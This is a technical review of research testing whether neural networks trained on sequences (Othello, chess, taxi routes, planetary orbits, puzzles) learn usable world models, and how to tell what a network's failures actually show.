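Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast between two networks that other researchers had trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, one on championship games and the other on synthetic games. Both almost always predicted legal moves. But the championship network scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while the synthetic network scored 0.98 and 1.00. When Vafa and colleagues replaced a tenth of the moves with random legal ones, 5% of the championship network's games stayed legal, compared with 97% of the synthetic network's.

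The compression score again mixes failure to track the board with use of other information that helps predict moves. Two openings that lead to the same board may reveal different things about the players, such as how skilled they are, and a good predictor of championship moves should use that information. It would then give different probabilities to the same move on the same board, which the test would count as an error. In random games, the board contains everything useful for predicting what comes next. This explanation doesn't apply to the collapse after detours, because that test required only legal moves.

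Vafa and colleagues also tested language models of the time on puzzles about who sits in which seat. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had one solution but scored only 0.21 on compression. These results are mostly of historical interest now.

### Chess opponents that look for errors

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) used chess to search directly for a network's weaknesses, whereas detours only put a network in unfamiliar situations. They tested whether the network was sound, meaning that its chosen next move is legal after every legal list of moves. A sound network need not be complete, which would require it to be able to produce every legal continuation. Balogh and Jelasity tested only for soundness because theorists have shown that no learner can be sure of finding exactly the right set of sequences from examples alone, even for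 simple automata, whereas soundness is possible in principle.

The network played black and always made its most probable move. White's moves were always legal, and each of five opponents chose them differently. The most aggressive opponent picked the legal move a that maximised

max P(b | game so far, a), taken over all illegal replies b.

It looked one step ahead for the position in which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. The network plays its top move, so the tester doesn't have to set a probability threshold.

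One of the networks had trained on 10 million random games, and 99.86% of its moves in ordinary test games were legal. Balogh and Jelasity started 1,000 games from ten-move openings in the training data and counted the games in which the network failed, either by making an illegal move or by wrongly predicting that the game was over. The table gives these counts as percentages of games.

| How white chose its moves | Any failure | Illegal move | Wrong ending |
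|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own preferred legal move | 17 | 6 | 9 |
| The legal move the network found least likely | 52 | 26 | 4 |
| The move that most misled a board probe | 54 | 13 | 38 |
| A random legal move | 67 | 9 | 16 |
| The move most likely to provoke an illegal reply | 97 | 45 | 50 |

The lowest figure is roughly what one would expect from the ordinary error rate. If 0.14% of moves are illegal and a long game contains 70 replies, about 9% of such games will include an illegal move. The highest figure shows that an opponent searching for errors could reach one from almost every opening. A tester who knew only that 99.86% of moves were legal would have had no sign of this.

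The breakdown, added up before rounding, accounts for only 26 of the 67 percentage points for random moves and 29 of the 52 for least likely moves. These were also the longest games, averaging about 107 and 97 moves after the opening, compared with around 50 for the other three opponents. The failures missing from the breakdown may therefore have come in games that ran past 150 moves, the length of the longest games in the training data. Balogh and Jelasity found that many of their networks began to fail abruptly at that point. Random moves drove the network to failure in two thirds of games, but much of that may be failure to handle long lists of moves.

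Balogh and Jelasity take the breakdown as a sign that the networks don't use an abstract board state, but it may have a simpler cause. These networks attach a learned code to each place in the list, and training never adjusted the codes for places beyond the end of the longest game. LLaMA networks, which encode places differently, could sometimes name legal moves past 150, although they made more errors before then.

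### What the chess networks trained on

The main experiment used 24 networks, one for each combination of six sets of games and four training goals. None was sound, but training on more games helped. With ordinary next-move training, the failure rate against random moves fell from 95% with 500,000 random games to 85% with 2 million and 67% with 10 million.

Networks trained on large collections of good games at first seemed much less likely to fail. One trained on 16 million human games failed in just under 40% of games against the most aggressive opponent. But when Balogh and Jelasity replaced the familiar openings with 20 random legal moves, it failed in 67% of games, and after 60 random moves it failed in 86%. They suggest that such a network tends to steer back towards familiar positions because it has learned to play good moves as well as legal ones. Like the shortest-path taxi network,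 it did best when the test let it stay in situations similar to those in its training data.

Human games also changed what counted as a failure. About 70% of the games in the collection stopped early, usually because a player resigned. When this network played against its own preferred moves, it failed in 29% of games. In most of these failures, it predicted an end that the rules didn't require, which is reasonable given how many games in the collection ended in resignation.

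An alternative training goal was to predict all the legal moves at each step instead of the one move played. With 10 million random games, a network trained this way lasted an average of 81 moves against the most aggressive opponent, compared with 52 under the original goal, but it still eventually failed in 99% of games. Balogh and Jelasity think the network learns the rules more directly this way.

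Another variation trained a board probe along with the network, in the hope that the network would learn to track the pieces better. On the 10 million random games, the share of squares that the probe read correctly from the network's internal states rose from 96% to almost 100%, but the network's failure rate against the most aggressive opponent hardly changed (97.2% without the extra training and 97.6% with it).

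### Did the networks use the board that the probes read?

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of the networks, the board states read by probes were encoded but not used, meaning they had no causal role. They offer three pieces of evidence besides the failed joint training.

If a network chose its moves from the board that the probe reads, causing errors in the probe's board should lead the network to make illegal moves that would be legal on that mistaken board. For the ordinary network trained on 10 million random games, only 14% of the illegal moves provoked in this way were legal on the probe's board. Usually the probe's board was accurate enough to rule out the network's move.

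They also compared the direction in which a small change to the internal state would most affect the probe with the direction that would most affect the next-move prediction. The two were almost at right angles in every network, which suggests that the probe and the prediction depend on different parts of the state. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly always close to a right angle.

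The remaining argument is that the opponent that tried to mislead the probe caused failures in fewer games than random moves did, 54% against 67%. The breakdown of failures casts doubt on this. Counting only the listed illegal moves and wrong endings, misleading the probe caused failures in 52% of games and random moves in 26%. If the remaining failures happened in very long games, misleading the probe was the more effective of the two.

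All the probes read the last layer, just before the network outputs a move, but a network might use the board state in its middle layers and keep only traces of it by the end. Balogh and Jelasity also didn't change the board state inside a network to see whether its move changed, as other researchers have done with Othello networks. Their evidence shows that accurate board probes don't guarantee legal play, but it is weaker support for the claim that these networks never use a board state.

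### Sound but incomplete

A chess network could be perfectly sound without having learned all the rules. If it never castled, for example, it would not have to learn when castling is legal, because soundness requires only one legal move in each position. Compression and distinction tests can detect this kind of gap because they cover everything a network accepts, but they require a threshold for what counts as accepted. Testers need both kinds of test to find out whether a network breaks the rules and whether it has learned all of them.

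One illegal move is enough to disprove soundness, however rare the position, but a search that finds no errors doesn't prove it. The most aggressive opponent looked only one step ahead, so a search that looks further ahead might find errors it missed.

### A missing map or a lost position

Even an exact proof that a network isn't sound doesn't show what is wrong with it. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) re-examined the taxi networks in *World Modeling in Transformers* and found that the same kind of failure had different causes in different networks.

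The random-walk network had an accurate internal map. Beckmann and colleagues averaged its internal states at each intersection, then used these average patterns to identify the car's position on new routes. For 99.6% of intersections, this method was right at least nine times in ten. They also trained probes to predict from the internal states where each turn would lead. At intersections left out of training, the probes predicted the correct next intersection for 89% of legal turns.

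An intervention showed that the network used these patterns. Beckmann and colleagues chose a destination that was one turn away from two intersections but required a different turn from each. While the car was at one intersection, they removed that intersection's pattern and added the other's. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the turn that was correct for the other intersection. It chose that turn in 8% of cases when they used random patterns, and never when they made no change.

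The network's errors came from losing track of the car's location. It stored the patterns of more than 4,500 intersections in a space of about 244 dimensions, so many of them overlapped. When the signal for the current intersection grew weak, the pattern of another could become stronger, and the network might then choose a turn that was legal at that other intersection but not at the current one. These errors were concentrated in cases where the car had already made at least 60 turns and was still at least 20 from its destination. Such cases accounted for 57% of the illegal turns but only 5.4% of the positions on the generated routes, and they were rarer still on routes like those in training, at 0.1% of positions.

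The compression score is meant to show whether a network treats two routes as leading to the same place. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the network's internal state at the end of both routes identified the right intersection. The failures arose later, during the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes the same and only moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The score here therefore depended heavily on how hard the rest of the journey was.

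Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the share of generated routes without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. Errors in tracking position therefore explain a good part of the network's failures, though the compression score remained well below 1.

In the shortest-path network, by contrast, patterns identified only 12.7% of intersections with the same reliability, and probes found the correct next intersection for 23.5% of legal turns. These results seem at odds with the 91% that Vafa and colleagues reported for their probe. Some of the gap may arise because Vafa and colleagues averaged over positions on typical routes and trained their probe to find whatever helped, while Beckmann and colleagues counted intersections and used average patterns. Still, the evidence that the shortest-path network lacks an accurate map it can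 use is much stronger than the evidence that the random-walk network lacks one.

Vafa and colleagues define recovery only in terms of outputs, so both networks fail under their definition. They describe the random-walk network as very far from having recovered the street map, which is true of the map its routes imply but wrong about the map represented inside the network.

A behavioural test that compared errors instead of counting them could have hinted at whether the network had a faulty map or had lost track of its position. If a street is missing from the map or in the wrong place, the network should make the same mistake there on route after route. If it has lost track of its position, its mistakes at a given corner should vary with the length of the route and the distance left. Wolfram and Schein, in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, looked for this kind of consistency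 in the language model GPT-4o. It made the same mistakes when they rephrased or translated a question, but often gave inconsistent answers when they asked for the same information in a substantially different way. They suggest that its answers may not reflect a single world model. The taxi results also leave open the possibility that a model has one consistent store of information but fails to retrieve it for some questions.

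## Testing what a network learns next from a few examples

The taxi and chess tests examine how a trained network continues the kind of list it was trained on. A tester can also teach the network something new and see how it generalises. Suppose we give each street corner in the taxi experiment a random colour, show the network a few routes, each labelled with the colour of its final corner, and ask for the colours of other routes. A network that keeps track of corners should give the same colour to all routes that end at the same corner, while one that relies on the last few turns should give the same colour to routes with similar final turns, even if they end at different corners.

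A few examples fit many different rules, so a network's answers to new questions depend heavily on its inductive bias. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test based on this dependence, called the inductive bias probe. The name is a little confusing because the test uses only the network's outputs, while other probes use its internal states.

### How the inductive bias probe works

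The simplest domain in the study is a row of positions. Something starts at position 1 and at each step moves right, moves left or stays. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares it to a frog on a row of lily pads. A network first learns to predict the next move from lists of moves. The state is the frog's position, which the lists never mention. The probe then has five steps:

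1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, so that all lists ending at the same position have the same label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled lists, which means training it further so that it outputs the label.
3. Have the copy label lists that it hasn't seen.
4. Repeat this 100 times with new random labels, starting from the original network each time.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of lists.

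Two measures summarise the comparison:

respecting states = share of same-state pairs with the same prediction

distinguishing states = 1 − share of different-state pairs with the same prediction.

The table shows invented predictions for four lists in four rounds.

| Moves | Position | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, stay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| stay, right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
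| right, right | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| right, stay, right | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two lists that end at position 2 get the same prediction in three of the four rounds, and so do the two that end at position 3. The network therefore scores 6/8, or 0.75, for respecting states. The four pairs of lists that end at different positions get different predictions in 4 of 16 comparisons, so the network scores 0.25 for distinguishing states. Even a perfect network would average only 0.5 on this second measure, because two positions get the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, which would make both scores here about 0.5.

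As with compression and distinction, a tester needs both measures, because a network that always answers 0 gives the same answer to lists in the same state, but also to lists in different states. Neither measure depends on whether the predictions are correct. If none of the 100 examples ends at position 3, the network can give either label to lists that end there, as long as it gives them all the same label.

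### Scores on lily pads and Othello

The study applied the probe to a transformer, an RNN, an LSTM and two Mamba networks. An RNN or LSTM processes a list one item at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size, and the Mamba networks work similarly. After training, all five networks almost always predicted legal moves, both for the frog and in Othello, where the state is the board.

In Othello, two lists of moves that lead to the same board nearly always contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could seem to track the board by checking only which moves had occurred. To make that harder, Vafa and colleagues used 210 openings made up of the same ten moves in different orders.

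In the table, the number before each arrow is for a network trained on the small datasets from random weights, and the number after it is for one that had first learned to predict moves.

| | Five positions: respecting | Five positions: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
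| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

Learning to predict the frog's moves generally helped. But after training on 20 million games of Othello, the transformer was no better than one with random weights at treating identical boards alike, and it was worse at telling different boards apart.

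Yet training on the same games helped the transformer a lot with ordinary questions about the board. After further training on whether black or white had more tiles, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% when it started from random weights. It also improved on two questions about where black's tiles were. A network can therefore get a low probe score and still have learned something useful about the board. It may represent the board along with other information, such as the order of the moves, and use that other information to fit 100 random labels.

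The scores that Vafa and colleagues published show a negative correlation between a network's probe score and its accuracy on these questions, although they say that networks with better probe scores do better. They report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 without their signs. Correlations recalculated from the published scores are almost exactly the same size, but negative. Most of the negative correlation comes from one network, an RNN with random weights. The summary probe score is the respecting score divided by one minus the distinguishing score. This network gets about 23 because its predictions were close to guesses and its distinguishing score was 0.99, while no other network gets more than 5. These correlations therefore don't support the claim that the probe predicts how well a network will learn new tasks.

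The scores also depend on the number of examples. With 10 examples instead of 100, the trained transformer scored 0.86 for respecting boards and 0.36 for distinguishing them. With 500, it scored 0.58 and 0.85.

### Boards with the same legal moves

If the networks don't generalise by state, they may generalise by a simpler proxy, the set of legal moves. The frog can move left, move right or stay at positions 2, 3 and 4, and only the ends of the row have different legal moves. A network can therefore predict every legal next move by sorting lists into "left end", "middle" and "right end". Questions about the next move can't show whether a network uses the state or the proxy, because both give the same answers. A new question can distinguish them if its examples give positions 2 and 4 different labels.

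A transformer can merge positions 2, 3 and 4 and still predict legal moves, because it can look back through the list and count again at every step. The state from which it predicts a move therefore needs to contain only the legal moves. An RNN that merged these positions would soon make a mistake, because it relies only on its summary, and a frog at 4 is one jump from the end while a frog at 2 is not.

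*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that a network can predict every next item perfectly even when the state it predicts from isn't a belief state, meaning that the state doesn't contain enough about the past to predict the whole future. Teoh and colleagues prove that if a network predicts every next item perfectly, and its current state and the next item are also enough to predict its next state, then each state must contain everything about the past that matters for the future.

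To look for this grouping, Vafa and colleagues calculated the distinguishing score separately for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. The transformer scored 0.46 on the first kind and 0.63 on the second. All five kinds of network showed such a gap, both in Othello and on the row of positions. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed board was often wrong but still had the right legal moves.

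Similarity could also produce some of this gap, because boards with the same legal moves may have more tiles in common. On the row of five, positions 2, 3 and 4 have the same legal moves and are 1.3 steps apart on average, while pairs with different legal moves average 2.3 steps apart. A network that generalised by closeness would show the same gap. Comparing positions 2 and 3 with positions 1 and 2 would be fairer, since both pairs are one step apart.

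The gap also doesn't show that a network has lost the information that distinguishes two states. The RNN showed the gap too, yet it must have kept the frog's exact position somewhere in its summary, because it always predicted legal moves and couldn't go back over the earlier moves to recount.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) found direct evidence that a transformer can keep such differences. They trained a small one on sequences of three-bit groups, in which the first two bits are random and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they don't. An ideal observer of these sequences passes through 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. A linear fit to the activity of all the layers together recovered the arrangement of the 36 states. The distances between states in the network matched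 the true distances with an R² (the share of the variation that a fit accounts for) of 0.95, compared with only 0.31 for differences in next-bit predictions. The last layer alone did not contain this arrangement, so a tester who examined only that layer might have concluded that the network had merged the states.

### Good orbits, bad forces

The best-known experiment in the 2025 study is about planets. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force

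F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that predicts positions also learns about forces.

They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. On new systems, its predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to reach here because a planet usually moves little between observations. Predicting that each planet will stay where it is would already account for about 99.8% of the variation within an orbit. But the network's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that rule's, so it had learned the motion very well.

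The researchers then created 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities, and fine-tuned a copy of the network on each. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict forces for the planets of our solar system. They supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor.

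Next, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They ran symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits the data, on five samples of 1,000 predictions. It found a different formula for each sample, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which includes neither the distance nor the mass of the star. As a control, they predicted each force from the two labelled cases with the most similar true states. Symbolic regression on those predictions found Newton's law in all five samples, so the examples were enough for a method that had access to the true states.

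Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the five formulas look more like attempts to fit erratic predictions. The samples were random draws from the same test set, so any consistent rule, even a wrong one, should have produced roughly the same formula each time. The simulated planets also have at most a thousandth of the sun's mass, and if m₁ is in solar masses, cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) is practically constant.

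The control also had the advantage of being given each planet's mass. The network received only positions, which reveal little about the mass of a light planet because it follows almost the same path whatever its mass. The network had to infer the effect of the mass from two labelled points on each test orbit. This can't explain the whole failure, though. For our own solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which makes the masses irrelevant, and the predictions were still poor.

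### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure partly to how the original experiment turned coordinates into tokens. The experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and the network learned a separate code for every bin. The codes started out random, so those for neighbouring bins were at first no more alike than those for distant ones. After training, the best linear fit from codes to coordinates had an R² of only about 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that without a better map of space, the network can't reliably calculate distances, let alone forces.

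In small networks trained on simple waves, they found that the quality of this map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.

However, a network that predicts positions so accurately must have precise information about location in some form. The figure of 0.86 measures only what a linear fit can recover from the codes at the network's input. It is better evidence that the information starts in a form that is hard for a linear fit to recover than that the network lacks it.

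Liu and colleagues then used plain numbers instead of bins. Small errors built up quickly when the network predicted many steps ahead. Adding noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this, and the predictions became better than with bins. Finally, they varied how many past positions the network was given and used linear probes to look for two sets of variables.

| Positions visible | Force: R² | Size and shape of the ellipse: R² |
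|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The physics explains this pattern. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

The acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass, so a network that sees only two positions needs something very like the force to predict the planet's motion. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue along it. The ellipse method also predicted more accurately, probably because noise in a single position affects the fit less.

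A network can solve the training task correctly by fitting ellipses, because the simulated planets don't pull on one another and every orbit is therefore an ellipse. Vafa and colleagues generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation. No orbit in the training data fits Newton's laws better than Kepler's. If their network also used ellipses, poor force predictions would show that it had learned a different theory from the one in the test, rather than no theory.

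A short context doesn't solve the problem in every case. In the simulations by Liu and colleagues, every star had the same mass, so two positions were enough to predict the next one. The stars in the original experiment had different masses, so a network would need at least a third position to infer how sharply the path bends.

The probes also show only what each network encodes, and both networks encode both sets of variables fairly well. To find out which set the 100-position network uses, one could give the planet a sudden push shortly before the end of the record. The earlier positions would then lie on one ellipse and the last few on another. A network that computes forces should follow the new ellipse, while one that fits a curve to the whole record should make wrong predictions.

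### Did fine-tuning cause the failure?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, blame the fine-tuning. They repeated the orbit experiment and used 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the training data to compare several ways of obtaining the force.

| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear fit to the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear fit to the unchanged network's internal states | 0.91 |
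| Fine-tuning only the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

The original network therefore contained much more information about the force than the fine-tuned one could output. Fine-tuning reduced the information about speed and distance in the network's internal states but left the information about mass intact.

However, the comparison changes both the method and the data. The linear fit used 10,000 orbits drawn from the same varied population as the training data, while every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass. Fine-tuning on the varied orbits might have done much less damage. The lack of variety explains the solar-system test better than the larger test of force strengths, for which Vafa and colleagues describe stars with a wide range of masses.

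A correlation of 0.91 also does not show that the network had learned Newton's law. It corresponds to an R² of about 0.83, which is lower than the R² of about 0.9 with which the ellipse-fitting network of Liu and colleagues encoded the force. When Internò and colleagues used symbolic regression on their linear fit, the best formula contained a 1/r² term and a leftover sine term. In one of the simpler candidates, 1/(1/r + 1.16), the force grows with distance.

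Fine-tuning can also hide a network's failure to learn. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted a simulated supernova poorly after training. Linear fits to their internal states had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the true energy. Fine-tuning a whole network raised the correlation to 0.71 by teaching the network something it had not learned before.

Putting the examples in a language model's prompt avoids this problem, because it leaves the weights unchanged. Vafa and colleagues gave three models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions in five simulated systems and the force at 10 of the 450 points in each. Most of the models' estimates for the other points were poor. But the researchers didn't state in the prompt that the numbers were forces, so the models may represent Newton's law and still have failed to connect it to the task.

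### Controls that separate the explanations

A tester who sees a network generalise badly after fine-tuning can check each possible cause with a different control.

| Possible cause | What to expect if it is the cause |
|---|---|
| The examples are too few or too narrow | A simple learner that has the true states also fails |
| Fine-tuning works badly | A small model trained on the same examples succeeds with the unchanged network's internal states |
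| The variable is in an awkward form | A flexible probe finds it where a linear one can't, and finds much less in an untrained network |
| The network uses a different correct theory | A few examples are enough to teach it that theory's variables, such as the length of the ellipse |

The comparison with an untrained network matters because a flexible probe can calculate the force itself from position information. A linear probe can partly do this too if the network merely transforms the positions in many different ways. For orbits, Internò and colleagues included the raw positions as a baseline, but not an untrained network.

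Their results do count against the idea that the information's awkward form is the main cause in their own network. In the early layers, a flexible probe recovered the force better than a linear one, but by the tenth of the twelve blocks the linear probe did slightly better (0.91 against 0.88). Information that is tangled across bins in early layers can therefore become easy for a linear probe to read in later ones.

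The network that saw only two positions could provide a direct check on fine-tuning, because its internal states contain the force almost perfectly. Suppose it were fine-tuned on a few labelled forces from orbits as varied as those in its training. If it still could not output the force, the fine-tuning would be at fault. If it could, and the 100-position network learned the length of the ellipse just as quickly but did poorly on the force, the two networks would have learned different theories.

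## Deciding what a failure shows

The orbit network may have answered questions about forces poorly for several reasons, such as the way its coordinates were split into bins. Only some of these reasons would mean that it had no usable information about the force.

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Someone who can multiply may still get a product wrong because the question was badly printed. *Position* cites a similar warning from the primatologist Frans de Waal that an animal's failure on a test doesn't show that it lacks the ability, because results often vary with the method.

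A failure is evidence that a network lacks an ability, but the strength of that evidence depends on the task. Suppose a network without the ability fails 95% of the time, and a network with it fails 60% of the time because the format is awkward. A failure is then only about 1.6 times as likely from a network without the ability as from one with it. If a better task cuts the failure rate of the network with the ability to 5%, a failure is 19 times as likely from the network without it.

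### Auxiliary demands

An auxiliary demand is something a task requires besides the ability under test. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, point out that removing such demands is different from making a task easier. An arithmetic test with larger numbers is harder but is still a test of arithmetic, whereas turning the sums into word problems means the test also requires reading.

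Researchers compared tasks with higher and lower demands on 13 language models with 1 to 70 billion weights. One question said that a chair and a coat cost $13 together and that the chair cost $10 more than the coat, then asked for the price of the coat. In the more demanding version, the model had to write the answer. In the less demanding one, the researchers checked whether it gave a higher probability to the correct answer, $1.50, than to the tempting wrong answer, $3. For grammar, they either asked the model which of two sentences was more correct or compared the probabilities it gave to the two sentences.

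Models generally scored better on the less demanding versions, and the gap tended to be smaller for larger models. The link between model size and the gap was statistically significant in three of the four areas tested, but not for trick questions like the one about the coat. In one model that Hu and Frank followed through training, the less demanding tests also revealed abilities earlier.

However, a choice between two answers can make a model look better than it is. A model that guessed the price would pick the correct answer half the time, but would hardly ever write it unaided. On the trick questions, small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting one, but they preferred strange answers to both. Their success in the two-way choice is therefore poor evidence that they could solve the problems.

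### Other causes and how to check them

The table lists six causes of failure that a tester can check before concluding that a representation is missing.

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Answer format | Ask for the same answer in another form, and ask an easy question in the original form |
| Length limit | Ask for the answer in short pieces, or ask the network to copy a finished answer of the same length |
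| Misread instructions | Add worked examples, or ask the network which of several moves the rules allow |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Try equally unfamiliar inputs that don't require the ability |
| A state that is present but not passed on | Read the state with a probe, then connect it to the output |
| Faulty items | Solve every item with a program, or have people check it |

Answer format can affect people's responses too, as the silhouette icons may have done in the shape and texture experiment. Also, a check tests only for the cause it was designed for. For example, the corrupted-map control for the taxi network tested for random wrong turns, but not for the network losing track of its position.

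### A task with a known middle step

Failures are usually hard to trace to a cause because nobody knows exactly what the network should compute along the way. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) avoided this problem by training small networks on a game with known intermediate steps.

In each round, the network receives a board with four masses, each in one of five slots. The total mass in slot 1 makes the board low (12 or less), high (24 or more) or neutral (anything between). A hidden switch starts off. A high board turns it on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. The next board is low, neutral or high with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼ when the switch is off, and ¼, ¼ and ½ when it is on. The network has to predict these probabilities, so it needs to identify the current board's category and retain some information about earlier boards.

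Three networks trained only on these predictions had average errors of less than 0.0003 bits. A predictor with perfect information about the current board but none about the history would have had an error of 0.0135 bits. Tsiokos then constructed 576 histories, each with a high or low board followed by up to eight neutral ones, and measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and correct probabilities. Each network's worst error was about 0.25, which is also the distance between the correct predictions for the two switch positions. The worst predictions were therefore as far off as if the network had made the correct predictions for the wrong switch position. A run of eight neutral boards has a probability of (¼)⁸, or about one in 65,000, so errors on such histories would barely affect the average.

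A linear probe could read the sum of slot 1 from the networks' internal states for 97–98% of boards, compared with 26–37% before training, so these failures don't show that the networks hadn't learned to add up that slot. For the other four slots, which don't affect the prediction, the linear probe's accuracy fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. A more flexible probe still read those sums correctly about 38% of the time, so the networks hadn't discarded the information entirely.

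Tsiokos distinguishes five achievements that people often lump together when they say a network "knows" an intermediate quantity. The examples in the table come from several versions of the experiment.

| Achievement | Meaning | Example of a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverability | A probe can read the sums | A linear probe read the unneeded sums for only 5–10% of boards |
| Computation | An output trained to give the sums gets them exactly right | It got all five right on 79–84% of boards |
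| Access | The sums reach the part of the network that makes the prediction | On 326 to 770 boards, the network's own sums gave the right category but its prediction didn't fit that category |
| Preservation | Exact sums survive further training | After one update to improve predictions, only 5 to 518 of 1,555 sums were still right |
| Reliable prediction | The network passes every prediction test | With exact sums supplied, one of three networks passed in the last experiment |

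In the terms used here, recoverability corresponds to "encoded", and access is closer to "used". The five need not come in order, and each can fail separately.

To test access, Tsiokos took networks that had learned to output the sums and connected that output to the prediction. A board counted as misread if the network's predictions fitted the wrong category better than the right one. Without the connection, the three networks misread 331, 725 and 637 of the 24,435 possible boards. They misread 259, 69 and 58 with a fixed copy of the sums connected, and 117, 43 and 39 when training could keep adjusting the sums. The connection cut misreads by a factor of between 1.3 and 17.

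Part of that improvement reflects a poor starting point. Networks trained only to predict, and not on the sums, misread 58, 328 and 87 boards in the three cases. The best of the connected networks misread fewer in two cases and more in the third. The experiment is good evidence that poor access caused many of the misreads, but weaker evidence that training on the sums and connecting them is better than training on the prediction alone.

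Exact sums nearly eliminated misreads when each possible value had its own input, leaving 0, 0 and 2 in the three networks. When the same sums were given as plain numbers, the counts were 317, 121 and 10. Even with separate inputs, two of the three networks failed at least one prediction test. Their listed errors exceeded the limit of 0.02 by less than 0.003, but wrong sums can't explain the failures.

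Unfamiliar histories might also have caused the failures. Tsiokos added long runs of neutral boards to the training data, but none of the nine networks trained only to predict passed every test. Of 162 histories examined more closely, 42 still had errors above the limit. Twenty of these coincided with a misread of the current board, three with a problem in carrying the switch forward, and 19 remained unexplained. These networks have only about 40,000 weights, so the proportions may be quite different in larger ones.

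### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, researchers at Apple started a public argument about how to interpret failures in much larger models with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models similar to o1 on four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is present.

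The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Their accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Around that size they also began to write less reasoning, even though they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't reason in a general way beyond a certain complexity.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiments mostly measured limits on output. Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, so the models had lost marks on impossible puzzles. This second objection is correct, even though Claude Opus wrote most of the reply and Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, dismisses it as an error-ridden joke. The revised Apple paper leaves the impossible puzzles out.

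However, impossible puzzles can't explain all the River Crossing failures. Shojaee and colleagues reply that most of the collapse begins at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable puzzles only. The model had little trouble with boats for two, which can carry at most three pairs across, or with boats for four, even with 100 pairs. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three. A boat for four makes the puzzle much easier, so the 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds. The success with boats for two matters more, because it shows the early collapse wasn't common to all reasoning models.

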